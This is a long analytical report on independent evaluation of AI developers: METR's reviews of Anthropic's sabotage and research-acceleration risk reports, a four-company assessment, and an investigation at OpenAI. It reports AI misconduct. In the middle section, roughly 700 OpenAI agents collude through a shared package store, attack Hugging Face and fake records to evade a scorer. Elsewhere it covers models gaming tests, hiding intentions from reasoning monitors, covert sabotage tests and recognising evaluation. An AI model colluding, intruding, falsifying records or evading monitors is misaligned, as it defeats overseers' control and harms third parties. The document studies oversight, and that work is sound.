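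Anthropic's expertise did not fully make up for its unfamiliarity with OpenAI's models. It used a text-only harness that its staff had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their software tools in about 6% of the conversations, often claiming to use a tool without doing so. In a test of whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own set-up, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' private reasoning between turns. A year later, OpenAI's staff identified the same fault in the harness used by ARC Prize, a small nonprofit.

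OpenAI's tests had a similar limitation. In one, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed to find particular models' weak points, and Claude's may have been different. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

Rival developers were more useful as a source of new tests. OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which went beyond OpenAI's usual priorities. A developer's staff can fail to think of a test however much access they have.

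The two companies were not entirely independent of each other. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each knew the other was about to publish. Nothing suggests that they agreed to be gentle, but a company that criticises its rival's model harshly can expect the same in return. Both also benefit if the public believes that AI models in general are safe enough to use. Anthropic expects such cross-company evaluations to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising.

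### What outside evaluators depend on

An evaluator who designs her own tests may still need someone else's permission and money to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over what the test needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the model.

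Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, is typical of one group. African researchers designed it, but they tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through commercial APIs, using free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial. They rated the independence of Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for its computing with a foundation grant, as high. No project that had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority was more than partially independent.

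Poverty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. Canada translated and analysed material but, much like Kenya, had no documented role in running the models. In the latest test, Kenya designed tasks about fraud and phishing, which the lead institutes ran and scored with their own tools. The automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice its mistakes had little control over it.

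The finding is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis. The larger problem for evaluators of dangerous capabilities is that none of the five projects that benchmarked capabilities documented access to unreleased models or to the internals of proprietary ones. The projects with high independence studied questions that didn't require a developer's cooperation, so they can't show that anyone could be equally independent while testing an unreleased model.

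METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the framework quite well. METR chose the tasks and the scoring rules, while OpenAI supplied the model. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or credits, which some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but not the evaluator's wish to be invited back.

Outside evaluators can also have the opposite incentive. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening discoveries do well with the media, with founders and on social media, which pressures evaluators to look for them. The two incentives won't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator may please the developer on one question and the media on another.

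An evaluator who moved into the developer's offices would have better access but not infrastructure authority, since the company could still take the access away. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as having that authority if she controls the resources for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw them at will. A developer could come closer to this by promising access to several models for a fixed term and giving up the right to end it early because of what the evaluator finds.

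## What have outside evaluators found once admitted to AI companies?

Much of the public record of what outsiders do with privileged access comes from METR. Between October 2025 and October 2026, it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments and one assessment covering four companies, and its staff worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all four reviews, but at least twice it based its agreement partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

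### Two reviews of sabotage risk

The first review concerned sabotage, in which a model acting on its own does something that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes code for its developer could hide a flaw in the code for a future model to exploit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025.

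METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team worked on Anthropic's drafts from 20 August until late October. The team asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions it expected to rely on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down, which would falsely reassure anyone who checks its reasoning for them.

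Anthropic first replied that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later discussed the problem publicly in another model's system card. METR needed expertise to know that the question mattered and a private channel to ask it. But Anthropic's staff already had the records and didn't look closely enough until METR pressed them.

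METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. This is thin evidence. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, METR would have had an 80% chance of missing the problem with a single interview. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models.

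METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was over whether Anthropic's tests would reveal simple bad intentions that the model didn't need to write down. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of these by the final version, which listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, including a few new ones. The published disagreements therefore understate how much METR disagreed with at first, and a reader can't tell from the numbers what Anthropic had originally claimed.

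METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In March 2026, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It doubted that Anthropic's assessment of the model's tendencies was sensitive enough, partly because Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more.

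METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have made that observation, and it came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage inside the company, which the public might not notice.

### The survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability that those tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace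 an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May. Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of whether AI was accelerating its research. METR identified several problems with the survey:

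- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand.
- The survey's opening told employees that it was one of the main inputs to a decision on whether the model had reached ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged people to give low answers.
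- Five employees first gave a higher answer than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with employees whose answers suggested less risk.
- METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and they had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It was especially doubtful that employees could say what a model might do at its best if they had spent little time with it.
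- Sixteen responses is a small number.

The follow-ups could have biased the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose four of the sixteen misread the question, two overstating the model's capability and two understating it. If the company follows up only on the high answers, it corrects the first two mistakes and leaves the others. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations but not the conversations themselves. It found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, and classed the follow-ups as a minor issue.

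METR also found a small factual error that a reader of the public report couldn't have found. Anthropic had written that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

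METR also made two criticisms of the argument around the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field because it assumed a model would automate AI research before it automated, say, work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate the claim deeply itself. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, since research might still become enormously faster if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the corresponding section in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

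METR's review depended partly on access and partly on an outsider's judgement. METR could have criticised the survey's sample size and its focus on full automation using only what Anthropic had published. It needed private documents to criticise the answer options and the wording, and private correspondence to find the missing answer. Finding these problems didn't require an employee's knowledge of how the model worked, and a competent pollster with the same documents would probably have noticed most of them. Anthropic's staff had all of this material before METR did, so a lack of access can't explain the error in the published result.

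METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had been using the model for months without credible reports of it automating research. Anthropic had privately supplied other reassuring evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR thought evidence from outside the company was still necessary. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and would have treated some of the problems as critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory.

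METR ran its own tests, which could have contradicted Anthropic, so its agreement is more informative than if it had simply accepted the survey. But a company can't wait for months of public use before deciding whether to release a model, and a model that stays inside the company never builds up a record of public use. The review also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, so when the review was published it no longer described the company's most capable system.

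METR published two versions of the review. In the original, METR judged Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. In the update, METR judged the version it expected after Anthropic made two corrections. The first was to say that an employee had not directly answered the key question. The second was to restore the word "modest". The survey had used it to describe the improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic's report had left it out. The omission slightly overstated the result, because employees who doubt that modest improvements would be enough may think that larger ones would be.

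The updated review drops these two criticisms and keeps the rest, including the verdict that the evidence was inadequate. METR (2026) recommends reading the original. Someone who read only the updated review would be told that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, when METR had found a significant one. By publishing both versions, METR kept a record of the error. Its 2025 review had only given a count of the issues in an earlier draft.

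Anthropic answered METR's questions, removed nothing from the review and did not veto publication, though it had the power to at the time. METR expected corrections to the report. These would make it more accurate but would not strengthen the survey. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested using evidence that doesn't depend on employees' impressions, such as changes over time in how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

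Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR published a review of the report's section on this risk on 20 October. In a heading, thezvi summarised METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The review appeared more than three months after 15 July, the last day the report covered. Even a careful document review may therefore be more useful for improving the next report than for deciding what to do about the models in the current one.

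### Four companies at once

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR assessed companies rather than particular models, without waiting for a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their research was advancing.

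METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR used the approved facts and public evidence to write a single public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made some small changes in response to their comments.

A company that controls the facts can still gain partial control over the conclusions. If it withholds the log that would prove a claim, an honest evaluator may have to weaken the claim or leave it out. METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and mentioned them in the public report only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

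METR disclosed all of this itself and attributed it partly to the need for good working relationships. More companies may agree to take part if the procedure shields them from comparison. But this also makes it harder for readers to learn which company has the weakest safeguards, which an evaluator with access to all four is unusually well placed to determine.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

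The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a particular software flaw to break into a target and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

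The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had got a flag by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Some agents tried to falsify the records, and the investigators found small faked entries in roughly 7% of those they examined.

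The investigators could learn this only by reading the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI had and the public did not. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, the records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were more likely to include agents that had attacked something. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. These came from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board, and some were already in the first set.

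The investigators then tested how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good way to check the data without relying on OpenAI's assurances, though OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted any messages, but they couldn't rule it out because OpenAI copied the messages only after agents had gained administrator access to part of its systems.

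The investigators also corrected mistakes during the extra visits. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that assigned work to many of the others. If they had published after the two days originally planned, they could have badly misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

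The three investigators had far more material than they could read. Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of words or word fragments, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it flawed. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's private files but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

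The investigators asked their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model built by the developer, did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but said they might not have noticed if it had. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, though no team of people could have read the material in six days.

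Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not question. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Neither group could therefore repeat the test with only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked anyone. The explanation of the agents' motives is based on what they wrote and did at the time.

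Before the investigation began, METR had listed what outsiders would need to explain an incident like this. The list included the ability to search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought it would also help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. The public can therefore learn a good deal from the investigation about what the agents did, but not how likely something similar is to happen again.

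The investigation also can't show whether OpenAI's account of the incident was accurate. The investigators were not asked to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report, and they did not see it before OpenAI published it. Because that report drew partly on their work, agreement between the two accounts is not independent confirmation.

In 2026, evaluators also spent three weeks at Anthropic and three weeks at OpenAI stress-testing each company's monitoring of its internal agents. Charnock et al. and METR report that the evaluators found flaws insiders had missed.

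### Did the companies choose a flattering sample?

This record may not be a fair sample, since companies agreed to all of these engagements and usually helped decide what they would cover. That is a reason for some caution about METR's agreement with Anthropic in four reviews out of four. If METR would disagree with the main conclusion of 30% of all such reports, it would still agree four times in a row about 24% of the time, even if every review were published. If companies also kept unwelcome reviews from being published, four published agreements would be even weaker evidence.

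Nobody has shown that a company did this, but readers could not easily have found out. Any participant in the four-company assessment could have left silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The public knows that four companies stayed but can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. Some parts of a company may be able to ask for a review that its managers wouldn't choose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

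The objection is much weaker against the faults that METR found. Even if Anthropic expected praise for its section on automated research, METR rejected the evidence as inadequate, and Anthropic let the criticism appear. METR did not need a representative sample of companies to establish that the survey's lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50%, or to identify the flaws in the monitoring systems. But these findings don't show how common such faults are at other companies. Companies that invite outsiders may be more careful than the rest, or under more pressure because something has already gone wrong.

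OpenAI's investigation came about in the second way. The company could not keep the attack on Hugging Face secret, because Hugging Face had its own records, so OpenAI had less control over which episode outsiders would hear about. It still chose whom to invite, defined the dates and could redact any non-public information. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

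The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this concern affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Developers' power to choose whether to admit evaluators can therefore influence an investigation after it has begun. This is a reason to give more weight to METR's specific findings, which other people with access could check, than to its tone. METR also took part in every engagement described here, and another evaluator might have found other faults in the same documents or accepted a survey that METR rejected.

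## What did outsiders with privileged access learn about the pace of research at Anthropic?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it mostly judged arguments the company had already written. Between August and October 2026, it instead used its access to measure whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change came from using AI to do the research. METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026.

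The pace of research matters for risk because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company needs six months to prepare for a dangerous ability it expects its models to have in eight. If progress doubles in speed, the ability arrives in four months and the safeguards are two months late. A speed-up from AI is also more worrying than one from hiring, since each better model can help researchers build the next one sooner. METR warned that this could make extreme and risky capabilities appear suddenly, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its report. In the most extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system would develop its own successor without human help.

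### Comparing two slopes

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmark results into one score. This is useful because a single benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly.

METR compared the trend in this score before and after October 2025. In outline, the method is to plot each model's score against its date, fit one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the slopes:

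acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month before

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a score that used to rise by 1 point a month would now rise by 1.9, and twelve months would bring as much progress as almost 23 months did before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic seemed to have progressed as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

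The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ratio of the slopes unchanged, but stretching one end of the scale would change it. Suppose a company's models rise from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The pace measured in points has doubled, but if the top 20 points cover only as much difficulty as 12 points lower down, the real pace has risen by just a fifth.

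When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, meaning that a year of recent work is equivalent to between 13 months and nearly three years of earlier work. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' models could distort the scale and 1.4 might be the misleading number.

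The earlier slope may also be a poor baseline. METR acknowledged reasons to think Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a more normal pace would have been 25% faster, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A single line through the earlier period would average the pace before and after such a change, so October 2025 could look like a turning point even if most of the acceleration had happened a year earlier.

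### What METR saw inside the company

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what they received. It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the answers used for grading
- records of how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms and hardware had used computing power over time
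- the amount of computing power used for training in many areas
- headcount, and which staff the company credited with which advances
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that teams produced
- internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model

They also held about 15 interviews. METR and Anthropic agreed beforehand on a wide range of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew the most about the subject at the company, met the team often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

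METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It had Anthropic's record of their scores, so it could reanalyse those but couldn't determine whether a model had done well by exploiting a flaw in a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's own tests.

Most of the team judged, from all the evidence they had seen, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed with this estimate.

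The conclusion is more informative because METR's staff had expected something else. Good ideas usually get harder to find, and AI progress has depended heavily on using more computing power, so METR thought a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. It was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster. According to thezvi, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the evaluators had just repeated what they already believed, they would have reported a smaller number. They could still have adopted Anthropic's interpretation of the data once inside, so readers would need to see what changed their minds to judge whether the change was justified.

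### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of the three recent ones as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively.

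Data from a few later models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a change of pace. Suppose a company's models have gained 1 point a month for years, and then a new model scores 6 points above the trend. If this was a one-time jump, models should still be about 6 points above the old trend six months later. If the pace has doubled to 2 points a month, they should be about 12 points above it. Someone whose data ends with the surprising model cannot tell which has happened.

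After Anthropic's Mythos model, someone looking only at public models could argue, as thezvi explains, that Mythos was a step up and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models made this harder to believe. METR thought they made a lasting change in the trend more plausible, though three models from one company over a few months is a small sample.

Measuring the pace of progress requires as much care with models' dates as with their scores. METR knew when most Anthropic employees first got access to each unreleased model, which Brinsa calls one of the most useful facts in the assessment. Dating released models by their public launch and unreleased ones by their first use inside the company would make recent progress look faster, because the newest models would get relatively earlier dates. Using the internal date for every model avoids this, but only the company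 can supply those dates.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration under way by October 2026. It called this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without the additional help from AI would have been 1.2. The company is then moving twice as fast as it did before, but about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would be moving now without that help. We can use the first figure to estimate how soon new abilities may arrive. The second is closer to a measure of how much AI is contributing to its own development.

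The interviews suggest that AI helps, but are less useful for estimating how much. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers mostly described AI as an assistant. METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff saw early signs that this might change.

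In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People voted with emoji, and a person's output can rise much faster than a company's. For example, a ten-week research project might involve five weeks of work by staff and five weeks of waiting for computers. If the staff became 12 times as fast, their part would take less than three days, but the project would still take about 5.4 weeks. Even if every poll answer was accurate, the company would finish such projects only about 1.8 times as fast.

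### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), this was relative to the pace without AI. METR read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

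METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The sentence in the public version would have been just as true of 1.1, and METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had said roughly two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

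Whether it is safer to estimate too high or too low depends on what readers will do with the number. Anthropic could reply that it had honest doubts about its estimate and chose the cautious side. But while understating a benefit to customers is modest, understating a sign of danger gives people less time to prepare.

The company's later figures were higher or at least more specific. In September, it estimated in the system card for Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5, and its next estimate, for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, so the rise between them only partly reflects a change in Anthropic's research.

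| Who made the estimate | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public risk report, August | Research with AI compared with research without it | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up, given as a minimum | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's benchmark index | Benchmark progress since October 2025 compared with before | 1.9 |
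| METR, with all developers' models | The same comparison with more models | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About 2 |
| Anthropic staff, Slack polls | A person's own productivity | About 12 |

### What could people learn without access?

In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the effect of AI on Anthropic's researchers from the company's published figures. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown as much. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, assuming that a line of new code was worth as much as a line of old code. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed, and AI-written code may well be longer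 or worse. Even if Kwa was right, limited access to computers may still slow research.

METR published tests of public models on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR updated its chart of time horizons with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the original chart, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

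Two of the new tasks are relevant to whether AI could run research by itself. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

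These failures are a reason not to read "twice as fast" as a statement about research in general. AECI, like most benchmarks, favours tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers can also train models on such tasks more easily, because a program can score each attempt immediately. A company's models might therefore improve twice as fast at solving set problems without improving nearly as much at deciding which problems are worth solving. But METR ran the new tests on public models, and much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models it could not use, such as Model 4, which might have designed a good evaluation.

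Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He draws on data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work, which he thinks is messier than any benchmark, and notes that Anthropic has not released similarly detailed data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models to users.

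Naam's objection is stronger against claims about how much AI can do today than against METR's claim about the rate of change. A success rate of 46% leaves people with plenty to do, but it had doubled in seven months. That figure comes from a different company, and outsiders cannot see the comparable evidence for Anthropic.

### Had an early warning threshold been crossed?

Anthropic's August report rated the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research as "low". Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because models had become too good for its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, which reviewed this part of the report separately, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low.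 But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two verdicts are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But if the warning threshold may have been crossed, the present safeguards may soon be inadequate, and a reader told only that the risk is low has no reason to expect that.

METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises at different levels of capability. It looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

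Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, the figure Anthropic used for comparison in August. Someone whose best estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, should think there is roughly a 40% chance that the true value is above 2, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They could honestly write "probably not yet" or "quite possibly already". The choice, like any judgement of whether a risk is acceptable, depends on which mistake would be worse. If the threshold is meant to give early warning, a 40% chance that it has been reached should be enough to trigger the warning.

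In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. By November, METR believed that something like this was happening. Its agreement that the risk was low covered only the models of 15 July, so it was sixteen weeks out of date when it was published. Anthropic had since finished training at least two more models. At twice the pace on which earlier reporting schedules were based, sixteen weeks brings about as much progress as thirty-two weeks did before.

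### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, a wider right than the one Reuters described for the embedded evaluators. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions."

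The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

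The redactions most weaken METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Readers who have none of those details have little basis for judging the forecast themselves.

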